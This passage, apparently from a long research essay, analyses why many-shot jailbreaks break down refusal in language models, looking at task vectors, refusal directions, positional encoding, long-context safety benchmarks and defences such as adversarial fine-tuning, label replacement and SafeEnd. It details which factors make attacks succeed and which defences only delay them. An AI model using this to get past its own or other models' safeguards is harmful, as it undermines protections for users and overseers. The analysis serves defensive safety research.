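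A vector's effect also depends on which token it is taken from. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, extracted task vectors from Gemma 3 models after up to 32 examples. More examples produced better vectors in 12 of 14 simple tasks, but the vectors generally worked only when they came from the colon directly before the answer. Vectors from other formatting tokens had almost no effect, even though a simple classifier could identify the task from them almost perfectly. A classifier that recognises a run of harmful dialogues in the middle of a prompt would therefore not show that a vector taken from there can cause compliance.

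Li and colleagues also found that the effect often faded during longer answers. When an answer combined several tasks, the vector supported only the first. A harmful answer may run to hundreds of words, but *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training can have most of its effect on the first few tokens of an answer. If so, the vector might only need to get the model past those tokens.

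### Is "answer whatever is asked" a task?

GPT-J can't infer from a single word whether to translate it or give its antonym, so the examples supply missing information. A harmful question already makes the user's request clear, so the shots only have to change whether the chat model answers, and a weaker refusal signal could have the same effect. Methods that look for a new mapping from inputs to outputs are therefore not well suited to studying compliance.

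Anthropic's insult and psychopathy tasks fit better, because their examples show a mapping the model would not normally follow. But for such personas, Bigelow and colleagues' steering vectors worked less well when they came from several examples, whereas Li and colleagues' task vectors worked better. Scaling the persona vectors to equal length may have hidden a gain in strength.

*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, by Sihui Dai and Mann Patel, tests whether examples teach a general rule of compliance. Dai and Patel gave four models between 4 and 128 examples of an assistant complying, varied the share in which the request was harmful, and measured how often the models complied with 1,404 new harmful requests. The harmful share made a statistically significant difference in all four models, though a small one in GPT-OSS-20B. It would have made no difference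 if the models had learned only that the assistant complies. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B, compliance generally rose with the harmful share. If the examples do form a vector in these three models, it is probably closer to "answer harmful requests" than to "answer everything".

Next, Dai and Patel kept the number of harmful examples fixed and placed harmless ones before them. They fitted the results with

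log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(1 + harmful examples) + β₂ log(1 + harmless examples)

The coefficient β₂ was −0.18 in Llama and −0.20 in Gemma, close to zero in OLMo, and 0.03 in GPT-OSS-20B. If the logarithms are natural, adding 31 harmless examples would lower Gemma's compliance from 50% to 33%. Llama and Gemma refused more often even though the harmless examples made the prompts longer and added benign text to compete with the request for attention. Dilution of the request would have made them refuse less often.

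A task vector could explain this result if the model builds it by averaging over the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples before it. If so, harmless examples would shift a compliance vector away from harmful compliance. The combination would also have to give recent examples more weight, because compliance was about 35 percentage points higher in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo when Dai and Patel placed the harmful examples just before the request instead of at the start.

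Training seems to affect what a model learns from the examples. In an early version of OLMo, harmless examples increased harmful compliance (β₂ = 0.09), but this effect disappeared after preference training. The early version may therefore have had something like a general "comply" rule, which later training separated from harmful compliance. The tests measured only behaviour, so they can't show whether the model's internal representations changed in the same way.

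Models can also learn the format of the examples without learning to comply. When every answer in the examples began with the same neutral word, Llama 3.1 8B copied that word in 87% of its refusals. A function vector extracted from harmful examples might therefore make the model copy their format on a new prompt while still refusing.

Other studies have found vectors that control compliance, but not by the methods Todd and Hendel used. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) subtracts the average activation on harmful prompts that models refused from the average on those they answered. Subtracting this difference from the activations often restored refusal almost completely, and adding it raised compliance, in some cases to 100%. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) obtains a compliance direction by contrasting system prompts. Neither vector comes from examples in the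 prompt, but Ball and colleagues took one from a few-shot jailbreak, and subtracting it stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded without it. This shows that the direction contributes to those attacks, but not that it can replace the examples.

### Testing transfer to a prompt without examples

A direct test would extract a vector from harmful shots and add it to the model's activations for a new harmful request with no shots. Todd and colleagues shuffle the answers among the questions as a control, but that wouldn't work here because the assistant would still comply in every shot. A better control would replace the compliant answers with refusals, or the harmful dialogues with harmless ones.

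The way researchers insert the vector matters even more. Suppose that a group of heads writes 10 units along the refusal direction for a plain harmful request. After many shots, they might write only 2 units because the signal has faded, or −5 because the shots actively oppose refusal. The table shows the refusal signal for a new request under each type of intervention:

| Intervention in a short prompt | Signal has faded | Shots oppose refusal |
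|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Overwrite the heads' output with their many-shot output | 2 | −5 |
| Add the change that the shots caused | 2 | −5 |
| Add the many-shot output itself | 12 | 5 |

Overwriting the output, or adding the change, weakens refusal in both cases, so a successful transfer by either method would be compatible with dilution. Hendel and colleagues' method has the same problem because it overwrites the whole activation, including any refusal signal already there. In this example, only adding the many-shot output itself, as Todd and colleagues do, distinguishes the two explanations, because a faded signal contains nothing that could oppose refusal in a new prompt.

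The test would also need vectors from harmless shots and from filler of the same length, as well as random vectors of the same size, in case any large addition disrupts refusal. If only the vector from harmful shots brought compliance close to the many-shot level, and its effect grew with the number of shots, dilution could not be the whole explanation, because the new prompt would be short and little else in it would compete with the request for attention.

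Failing to find a function vector for harmful examples would be less informative than finding one, because a model can evidently learn from examples without forming a vector that current methods can recover. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) extracted vectors for two tasks involving negated sentences. For finding the negating word, the vectors achieved about 80% to 90% accuracy without examples in the prompt. For identifying the part of the sentence that the word negates, they achieved between 0% and 50%, even though the models had answered all of these test questions correctly with examples.

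### Disabling the heads

If a few attention heads carry compliance from the shots to the answer, disabling them in a many-shot prompt should restore refusal. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, ran a similar experiment with classification examples whose labels were systematically wrong. As the number of examples grew, GPT-J increasingly chose the specific wrong label the examples suggested, so it was copying the pattern rather than becoming confused. The predictions from its intermediate layers were similar after correct and incorrect examples up to about layer 13, then diverged. Disabling all attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy after incorrect examples from 37% to 48%.

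Halawi and colleagues then identified five heads in late layers that copied the false labels. Removing these heads, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples across 14 datasets. Accuracy after correct examples barely changed. Researchers could run a similar test on a many-shot jailbreak by finding the heads with one set of harmful requests and disabling them on another. They would need to check that the model refuses rather than producing nonsense, and that disabling random heads in the same layers has much less effect.

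If dilution causes the jailbreak, disabling the heads that read the shots should have little effect on it, because the heads that contribute to refusal would still receive too little information about the request. The two groups of heads may overlap, however. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* cites work by Deng and colleagues in which safety and the continuation of the text compete at identifiable attention heads. Disabling a head that carries both signals would remove the safety signal along with the continuation signal.

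Blocking only that head's attention to the shots would not solve the problem, because the softmax would shift that attention to the remaining tokens, including the request, which would also reverse any dilution in that head. Researchers could instead subtract the shots' contribution from the head's output and leave its other attention weights unchanged. If refusal returned, the shots must have been contributing something that opposed it.

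### More than the opposite of refusal?

A vector that transfers might simply point away from the refusal direction. To find out, researchers could split the vector v into a part along the refusal direction r̂ and a perpendicular part:

v = (r̂ · v) r̂ + v⊥

They could then add each part separately to test which one produces the vector's effect. The cosine similarity between v and the refusal direction isn't enough to tell. If it is −0.6, the perpendicular part still has 80% of v's length, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. That part might produce the effect, or it might encode only the layout of the shots.

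If only the part along r̂ produced compliance, the shots would work by suppressing refusal. This would still differ from dilution if the vector opposed refusal when researchers added the many-shot output itself. If the perpendicular part were enough to produce compliance, the model could comply with its refusal signal at full strength, which dilution cannot explain.

The perpendicular part could still contain other safety signals. Chua and colleagues found that an attack can suppress only the harmfulness signal, so researchers should also remove the harmfulness direction from the vector. Even then, they might miss other directions that contribute to refusal.

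The insult task avoids this difficulty because losing the refusal signal would not make a model abusive. If a vector from the insult examples made the model abusive in a prompt without examples, the vector would have to carry a learned behaviour. Malicious requests might still work differently, so researchers could check whether the same heads produce both vectors and whether disabling those heads prevents both the insults and the harmful answers.

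## Does refusal fail at positions that safety training never reached?

A long prompt also places tokens further apart than they were in most safety training. If refusal depends on patterns that the model learned over short distances, it might fail over long ones, regardless of the text in between. Whether this positional out-of-distribution effect is plausible depends on how a transformer represents position.

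### Rotary positions

Position encodings come in two main kinds. An absolute encoding uses a token's position counted from the start of the text, and a relative encoding uses the distance between two tokens (*SELF*, 2025). GPT-3 uses an absolute encoding. Llama, Qwen and many other current models use rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens.

To score an earlier token, an attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from the earlier one. Rotary embeddings divide both vectors into pairs of numbers, treat each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turn the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair i turns by θᵢ radians per token. For a query at position p and a key at position t, the score is proportional to

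Σᵢ |qᵢ| |kᵢ| cos((p − t) θᵢ + φᵢ)

Here |qᵢ| and |kᵢ| are the lengths of the two arrows and φᵢ is the angle between them before the rotation. The scores depend on the positions only through the difference p − t, so a 50-token prompt at positions 100,001 to 100,050 gets the same scores as one at positions 1 to 50, apart from rounding errors. In these models, a late position has no effect of its own, though an unfamiliar distance between tokens can still matter.

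The effect of shifting token positions can depend on the encoding. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) describes a method that moves every token in a sentence later by the same amount, which changes absolute positions but preserves the distances between tokens. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports a similar test on models for the SwiftKey phone keyboard. The score was how often the right word appeared among the top three suggestions. With an absolute encoding, the shift lowered it from 30.0 to 24.2, but with a relative encoding it went from 29.1 to 30.1.

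This narrows the positional explanation of jailbreaks. In a many-shot prompt, the target request comes last, so it is as close to the start of the answer as in a short prompt. Only the distances to the shots, the system prompt and the start token are unusual. A positional failure is more plausible when padding or a reasoning trace follows the request and puts it far from the answer. Shah and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused more often as they moved the request towards the end of the context, which fits this explanation. But the same thing would happen without any gap in safety training if the model attended more to recent text.

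### How developers extend the context window

The pairs turn at different speeds. In a head with 128 dimensions and the original rotary settings, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, while the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to turn full circle. Over a training length of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns by at most 27 degrees. At a distance of 32,768 tokens, it turns by 217 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training.

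Developers can avoid such angles by dividing all positions by a constant. Dividing by 8 turns position 32,768 into 4,096, but it also makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. Developers can also slow the rotation by raising the base, the constant that sets its speed. Raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 reduces the slowest pair's rotation over 131,072 tokens to about 18 degrees. Developers usually combine these changes with further training on longer texts.

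Meta described this process for its open Llama 3 models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It used a base of 500,000 and did most of the pretraining with a window of about 8,000 tokens. It then increased the window to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens of text.

Even when a model trains on long texts, relatively few of the token pairs it sees are far apart. In a text of L tokens, the share of pairs at least d tokens apart is about (1 − d/L)². If every text filled the window, only 25% of pairs would be at least half a window apart, and 6% at least three quarters. The actual shares are lower because many texts are shorter than the window. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) found shares below 20% and 5% for a 2,048-token window. It also found that how often a model encounters particular distances in training strongly affects how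 well it uses its context.

### Why safety data are usually short

A typical refusal example consists of a harmful question and a brief reply. Long examples are scarce and expensive. For the long-context safety benchmark in *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had 46 annotators search for documents and write instructions by hand, and they acknowledge that the cost makes this hard to scale. A separate project also named *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes existing safety datasets such as HH-RLHF and BeaverTails as relatively short. Developers also train guardrails almost exclusively on short text, according to *LongGuard*.

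Llama 3's fine-tuning examples were also mostly short. Meta's report recommends mixing in only 0.1% synthetic long-context data, and Meta used only short contexts in preference training. However, Meta also fine-tuned the models on examples of safe behaviour after unsafe demonstrations, so Llama 3.1 had probably seen refusals late in long contexts, at least in many-shot prompts.

The hypothesis is that pretraining teaches a model to use information across long distances, but what the model learns about refusal from short prompts doesn't fully carry over to those distances. If so, refusal should change with distance even when the content stays fixed. The attention heads that carry information about the request might write a weaker or different signal at unfamiliar distances, or they might write the usual signal but later layers might respond to it differently than in short prompts. Neither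 failure is inevitable, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

*Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* (2026) shows that a component trained on short sequences can fail at new distances, though its experiment did not involve refusal. The component approximates a model's attention using compressed vectors. The researchers took 2,048-token texts and shifted the last 256 queries to later positions while leaving the keys in place, which increased the distances without changing the content. They measured error as the divergence between the approximate and original attention, which is zero if the two are identical. With training on short sequences alone, the error reached 0.098 at a shift of 4,000 tokens and stayed near 0.09 up to 14,000. After training that included shifted positions, it was 0.026 at 4,000 and 0.032 at 14,000.

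### Safety in long documents

Lu and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,543 cases, each pairing a risky instruction with documents on a related subject. The documents averaged 5,424 words. They ran each case twice, with the instruction once before the documents and once after, and counted the case as safe only if both replies were safe. For comparison, they also gave each instruction alone and judged the single reply. The table's last column is the square root of the score for both orders. This gives the safety rate of a single long-context reply if the two orders were equally safe and their outcomes independent.

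| Model | Instruction alone | Both orders safe | Estimated single reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 25.9% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 37% |

The stricter scoring could explain most of the fall in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, but not the fall in Llama 3.1 8B. The outcomes are probably correlated because both versions contain the same instruction. If so, the estimates are too high and the real falls are larger.

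The instruction alone is also an imperfect baseline, because removing the documents changes more than the prompt's length. Some cases ask the model to summarise or rewrite the documents, and without them the model may have nothing harmful to work with.

Two follow-up tests suggest that content matters at least as much as distance. In 400 cases with contexts of matched length, all four models tested were least safe with relevant documents, and about as safe with random words as with irrelevant documents. In the other test, Lu and colleagues built contexts of increasing length from the most relevant paragraphs of 200 long cases. Safety in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then barely changed. A context that short is unlikely to create unfamiliar distances. Safety in the Llama 3.1 models kept falling as the context grew, which is consistent with a positional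 effect, dilution or the accumulation of relevant material.

These contexts are also fairly short. They average roughly 7,000 tokens, which fits within the window Meta used for most of Llama 3's pretraining, so only the safety training could have failed to cover such distances.

Huang and colleagues' benchmark covers longer contexts. Each question has four possible answers, which range from a failure to understand the task to a safe and relevant response. The table shows how often six models chose the safe response at different maximum lengths, before any extra safety training:

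| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.8% | 44.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.4% | 49.8% | 49.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 36.7% | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| InternLM 2.5 7B | 40.9% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| InternLM 3 8B | 48.4% | 48.8% | 49.2% |

Performance does not generally decline, but the test is not very sensitive to length. The samples average 41,900 tokens, and Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of those that exceeded the 32,000-token limit. Raising the limit presumably left many samples unchanged. Choosing a safe answer from a list is also easier than producing one, so a model could do well on this test and still fail to refuse.

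Their training experiments bear more directly on the hypothesis. They fine-tuned models on safe answers to long prompts, or on the same questions and answers with the long context removed. Both versions also included ordinary long-context training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, the safety score rose from 43.2% to 54.5% with the long version and 50.4% with the short one. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 51.4% to 63.7% with the long version and 59.1% with the short one. In both models, more than 60% of the improvement therefore came without any long safety examples. The rest could reflect practice at long distances or at recognising harm inside a long document.

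### Refusals that rise and fall

Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding agent tasks with random tokens made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more often and Grok 4 Fast less often. The direction of the effect can also change within a single model. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate fell slightly with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then rose sharply as the prompt approached the model's maximum length. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000.

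Steady dilution would not produce this pattern, because random tokens contain no harmful content and should only lower refusals as they take attention away from the task. A positional failure could move refusals either way, since a distorted signal might be too strong or too weak, but this makes the explanation hard to test. General confusion could also produce the pattern. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range where its refusals rose.

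Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that long tasks may be unfamiliar to models trained on short sequences, and that rotary attention may handle very distant tokens badly. They did not test either idea. They also accessed most of the models through an outside provider, whose own safety filters may have affected the results.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested 15 frontier models, which usually refused harmful requests that were stated plainly. If refusal generally failed at certain positions, these requests should have been affected too. The models refused less often when they had to assemble the harmful aim from scattered fragments, particularly in longer contexts. They could often find and combine the fragments when the content was harmless, and more reasoning effort led to more refusals when it was harmful. The difficulty therefore seems to lie largely in recognising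 harm in what they have inferred, rather than in reaching distant text.

The best behavioural evidence for a positional effect is that attack success rises late, near 128,000 tokens, and that guardrails still lose some recall when a harmful passage fills the whole context. Kim and colleagues call for safety mechanisms that take position into account, but neither they nor *LongGuard* changed the distances between tokens while keeping the text the same.

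### A weaker signal or a rotated one?

To measure refusal inside the model, researchers usually fit a refusal direction on short instructions, as Arditi and colleagues did. Zhao, Fu and colleagues fitted one for Qwen3-14B on plain instructions, then used it to measure refusal after up to 31,000 tokens of reasoning. If the model represents refusal along a different direction in long contexts, the fitted direction will capture only part of the signal.

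Suppose that the refusal component is 10 for a harmful request in a short prompt and 0 for a harmless one. Three different changes would all reduce the reading for the harmful request to 5:

| Change in a long context | Harmful reading | Harmless reading | Length of refitted direction | Cosine with old direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal halves | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| The signal rotates by 60 degrees | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
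| Every activation shifts by −5 | 5 | −5 | 10 | 1 |

In Zhao, Fu and colleagues' experiment, the reading for harmless requests barely changed. This is evidence against a general shift, but it doesn't show whether the signal weakened or rotated.

Refitting the refusal direction at each context length would show whether it has changed. Researchers could place harmful and harmless requests in the same filler and take the difference between their mean activations. The magnitude of the new vector measures how far apart the two groups are, and its cosine with the original vector measures how far the direction has turned. Sampling noise lowers the cosine even if nothing has changed, so researchers should first estimate this effect by comparing two directions fitted on separate sets of short prompts.

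Researchers could then add the old and new directions separately to activations in a long prompt. If only the new direction causes refusal, the later layers respond to the rotated signal, and the low reading was a measurement error. If only the old direction causes refusal, the rotation could explain why the model complies.

No published study appears to have refitted the refusal direction at positions late in a long context. This gap matters because Lampinen and colleagues found that directions for truth and ethics can reverse during a conversation. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal, which is another reason for caution.

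### Shifting positions without adding text

The cleanest test of the hypothesis changes the position numbers in a short prompt and leaves the text alone. The model then has no examples to copy and no extra tokens competing for attention. There are three useful versions:

- **Shift everything.** In a rotary model this should change nothing, so it checks that the code works.
- **Leave a gap before the request.** The start token and system prompt keep their positions, and everything from the request onwards moves later. This imitates the distances in a many-shot prompt.
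- **Leave a gap after the request.** Only the template tokens and the answer move later. This imitates a request followed by padding or a long reasoning trace.

Researchers would measure refusals of harmful requests and accuracy on harmless ones as the gap grows. No published study appears to have run this test on refusal, but very similar tests exist for other abilities.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the information needed for a problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the whole problem exactly in 970 of 1,000 cases from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Performance still dropped when they hid the filler from attention and kept the position numbers unchanged, so they conclude that length alone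 hurts performance.

Liu repeated the hidden-filler test on MMLU and found that Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. These losses can't be attributed to length alone, because hiding the filler also causes errors. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B had to recall a number from 32,000 tokens of neutral text, its accuracy was 96% to 99% with the text visible and 48% to 54% with it hidden. Hiding the text leaves a gap larger than any that models encounter in training, and this gap causes the additional errors.

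A drop in refusals across a gap would not prove that real long prompts fail for the same reason. To test that, researchers would need to repeat the experiment at the same distances with visible neutral text. But if the model still refused across the gap, the positional explanation would be hard to defend, because the gap seems to be at least as disruptive as ordinary filler.

Researchers could also fine-tune two copies of a model on the same short refusals, one with normal positions and one with gaps of varying size between positions. If unfamiliar distances cause the failure, the copy trained with gaps should refuse more reliably in long prompts, even though neither copy was trained on long safety examples.

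## What do defences reveal about the cause?

Defences against many-shot attacks also test what causes them, because each defence changes one thing and lets researchers see whether refusal returns. For guardrails, chunking and attention sharpening acted directly on length and attention. Most defences for chat models instead fine-tune the model or edit the prompt before the model reads it. These defences give only indirect evidence about the cause, because a strong enough push towards refusal could offset either a faded safety signal or a learned habit of compliance.

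### Training that moved only the intercept

Anthropic tracked its models' many-shot curves through ordinary safety training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose, so harmful answers became less likely with no shots, but the exponent did not fall. Part of the rise could have been an artefact, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, which raises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of any answer the model would not have chosen. However, adjusting the temperature, a setting that can spread the probabilities out again, undid only a small part of the rise.

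The researchers then trained models on the attack itself. The prompts had 1 to 10 shots with every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, but the final answer was always harmless. They tested the trained models with up to 30 shots. After about a billion tokens of this training, the intercept had risen again, while the exponent for harmful answers had hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on an early version of Claude Instant, with attacks of up to 10 shots in the mix, had the same effect. Anthropic wrote in its summary that training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

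We would expect this on a Bayesian account if training lowers the prior on compliance but doesn't change the evidence in each shot. But the result is also consistent with dilution. If training doubled the strength of the refusal signal, and a long context still shrank it by the same proportion, the curve would start higher and keep its slope.

A positional failure fits the evidence less well. If refusal broke down beyond the lengths covered in training, the extra training should have helped up to about 10 shots and helped less beyond that. Anthropic reports that the whole line shifted, with no such break. However, 30-shot prompts are short compared with those in which unfamiliar distances are a plausible cause of failure.

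The unchanged exponent may also be weak evidence about compliance. Training flattened the curve for harmless answers, so harmless examples no longer made a harmless answer more likely. Anthropic attributes this to the model having already learned what such answers look like. The training never used harmful answers as targets, so the model could still learn their style and length from the shots. Wording probably accounts for most of the NLL of a long answer, so the slope could have stayed the same even if the shots had become less effective at producing compliance. The curves for the trained models show NLL rather than success rates, although Anthropic reports in its summary that harmful outputs eventually appeared.

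### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery had more success with about 4,000 training examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on prompts with 8 or more shots of an assistant giving harmful or insulting answers, followed by a final reply that was a refusal or a polite answer. Half of these prompts used random substitutes for the standard user and assistant labels. The researchers added ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles to protect the model's other abilities.

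The slopes in the table give the change in the logarithm of the NLL each time the number of shots doubles. The last two columns show how often two judges rated the model's answers inappropriate, with standard labels and the longest prompts.

| Questions | Slope, untuned, random labels | Slope, tuned, standard labels | Slope, tuned, random labels | Inappropriate, untuned | Inappropriate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
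| Harmful, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 | 44–46% | 2% |
| Harmful, set 2 | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful, set 3 | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 21–22% | 4% |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 96–97% | 0–3% |

With standard labels, the untuned model's slope was also −0.013 on insults but steeper on the three harmful sets. Training used only the first harmful set and the insults, so the improvement carried over to two sets of questions outside the training data. Some slopes became positive, meaning that more harmful shots made the harmful answer less likely. In the tuned model, a series of harmful dialogues seems to act as a cue to refuse.

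The slope for the first harmful set remained clearly downward. Extrapolating from it, Ackerman and Panickssery expect the tuned model to begin failing on that set at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. Their training may also have only delayed the attack on those questions.

They suggest that their results differ from Anthropic's because of the random labels, since the tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set without randomly labelled examples. Another difference is that they never tested the model on longer prompts than it had seen in training. They stopped at 48 shots, the most that reliably fitted into the 8,192 tokens they give as the model's window, although Meta had extended Llama 3.1's window to 128,000 tokens. Anthropic's test was harder, using prompts with up to three times as many shots as in training.

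The starting model also matters, because Meta had already trained its Llama 3 models against many-shot attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery may therefore have been strengthening an existing defence. Even with Meta's training, 48 shots jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B on almost half of the requests in one set. But Kim and colleagues got no harmful answers from the same model with 512 shots, and Ma and colleagues found that the attack's success stopped growing after 64 shots. Meta's training may therefore have limited the growth in success more in long prompts than in short ones. However, these studies used different shots and requests, and none compares the model with a copy that lacks Meta's training.

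### Does the defence damage in-context learning?

Ackerman and Panickssery used a parity task to check Anthropic's warning that blocking the attack could damage ordinary in-context learning. Each example paired a string of 16 ones and zeros with the matching string of "odds" and "evens". The prompt gave no instructions, so the model had to work out the rule. With 1 to 64 examples, the tuned model did about as well as the original. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded harmful.

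Training can therefore make a model ignore harmful examples while it still learns from harmless ones. This doesn't show that the two abilities use different circuits, because the model might read both kinds of example with the same attention heads, and training might change only what later layers do when the pattern is harmful. The parity task is also an easy test, because the training data included number puzzles. A more informative test would check whether the tuned model still picks up a harmless persona or an unusual style from a series of dialogues.

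One of their failed defences hints that the jailbreak shares a mechanism with normal in-context processing. They tried steering the model with vectors that represent the user and assistant roles, to help it tell its own words from the attacker's imitation of them. Every version strong enough to stop the jailbreak also disrupted normal in-context processing. This is weak evidence, though, because strong steering can damage a model in many ways.

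Their results also show that the slope reveals little about behaviour. On insults, a slope of −0.013 means that the average NLL per token fell by only 7% to 15% between 1 and 48 shots, depending on the base of the logarithm. Meanwhile, the share of inappropriate answers rose from 2% with no shots to 42% with four and 96–97% with 48.

For the same reason, a flat slope alone does not show that a defence has removed the cause. In another experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful answers, hoping it would better distinguish fake replies from real ones. This flattened the slopes remarkably well, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning to misbehave. The model may have learned the style of harmful answers during training, which would leave it less to learn from the shots.

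### Replacing the role labels

A developer can strip the standard role labels from a user's text before the model reads it, so an attacker has to mark the speakers in some other way. Ackerman and Panickssery imitated this with their random labels, which cut the rate of inappropriate answers at the longest prompts to 1% or less on all three harmful sets, even without fine-tuning.

Dilution does not easily explain such a large drop. The prompts contained the same harmful dialogues and were roughly the same length, so the request had about as much competition for attention and was about as far from the rest of the text. The labels changed how the model interpreted the text. It may have failed to recognise the pattern, as Ackerman and Panickssery suspect of a model this small, or it may have read the harmful answers as the user's words rather than its own. In either case, the amount of text alone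 was not enough to produce the jailbreak.

Changing the labels left most of the insults in place, possibly because a model can insult someone who asked a harmless question without first overcoming a refusal. Four shots with random labels already produced abuse in 40% to 51% of answers, so even a pattern that the model reads poorly may be enough. Models are much less likely to comply with harmful requests to begin with, so a weakened pattern may not be enough to make them comply.

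Anthropic found that unfamiliar formats did not weaken the attack on Claude 2.0. Replacing labels may therefore protect mainly models that have trouble following unfamiliar ones. Ackerman and Panickssery expect this defence to help larger models less than fine-tuning would.

### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

Anthropic also tested two defences that change only the prompt, against attacks of up to 205 shots on Claude 2.0. Placing 20 examples of refusal before the longest attack lowered its success rate from 61% to 54%. Placing a warning before the attack and another after the request lowered the rate to 2%.

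The small effect of the refusals is about what we would expect if the model were adding up evidence. Suppose each refusal cancels one compliant shot, so that 205 shots become worth 185. The average success rate over Anthropic's four categories rose from 46% at 128 shots to 59% at 205, so losing 20 shots should lower it by three or four percentage points. The measured drop was seven points. With 256 test questions, each rate has a standard error of about three points, so the measured drop is compatible with the predicted one. Under simple dilution, the extra text should have made the attack slightly more successful.

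The warnings contained no examples, so they can't have worked by outnumbering the harmful ones. They told the model that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. If a long context had diluted the model's safety instructions, repeating them next to the answer should restore refusal. But a model that has learned a pattern from examples can also abandon it when instructed to, so the result is compatible with both explanations.

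Anthropic always used the two warnings together, so the results don't show whether the one at the end produced most of the benefit. Anthropic also left the warnings' effect on harmless requests to future research. A model that refused every request when given the warnings would have scored just as well on this test.

### One refusal after the request

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* suggests that the end of the prompt matters most. Kejia Chen and colleagues propose SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example after the user's request. The example is a question about bypassing security checks and a short refusal. The table gives the success rates of many-shot attacks on HarmBench and compares SafeEnd with a defence that inserts ten examples of safe behaviour into the prompt.

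| Model | No defence | Ten safe examples | One refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

The researchers label these results as 32-shot, but the figures for Llama and Qwen without a defence look like their highest rates at any prompt length. In the separate test of longer prompts, Llama peaked at 63.5% with 64 shots, and Qwen reached 39.5% only by 256 shots.

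One appended example could offset 256 shots because it only has to outweigh their combined effect, which grows slowly as shots are added. In log-odds, increasing the number of shots eightfold, from 32 to 256, raised Qwen's average success rate by about 0.8, while the appended example lowered it by about 2.9 at the longest length.

Position matters a great deal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same example lowered the success rate from 63.5% to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt, to 42.5% in the middle of the shots and to 4.2% after the request. In log-odds, its effect was about 16 times as large after the request as at the start.

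This is difficult to reconcile with the theory behind the method. Kejia Chen and colleagues treat the shots as a kind of fine-tuning and the refusal as a training step in the opposite direction. They say the refusal is powerful because safety training has taught the model to answer many harmful requests with a narrow set of refusals, which would produce an unusually strong gradient. But their formula adds up the effects of the examples without regard to order, so it doesn't explain why moving the same refusal changes its effect so much. They don't measure the gradient or report any activations with the defence in place.

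Their description of the repair also conflicts with how attention works. They write the activation shift at the request as the sum of a harmful shift from the shots and a safe shift from the appended example. But tokens attend only to earlier tokens, and the example comes after the request, so the safe shift is exactly zero there. The example's refusal can affect only later tokens, including those where the answer begins.

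An example at the start or in the middle could change the request's activations, but those positions worked much less well. So the model can apparently refuse the request again without representing it differently. The information it needs may still be present after the shots, as in the short jailbreaks that suppress refusal while the harmfulness signal stays high. This would limit the role of any attention dilution while the model processes the request, but not of dilution at later tokens that attend to the request.

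### Why would the last example matter so much?

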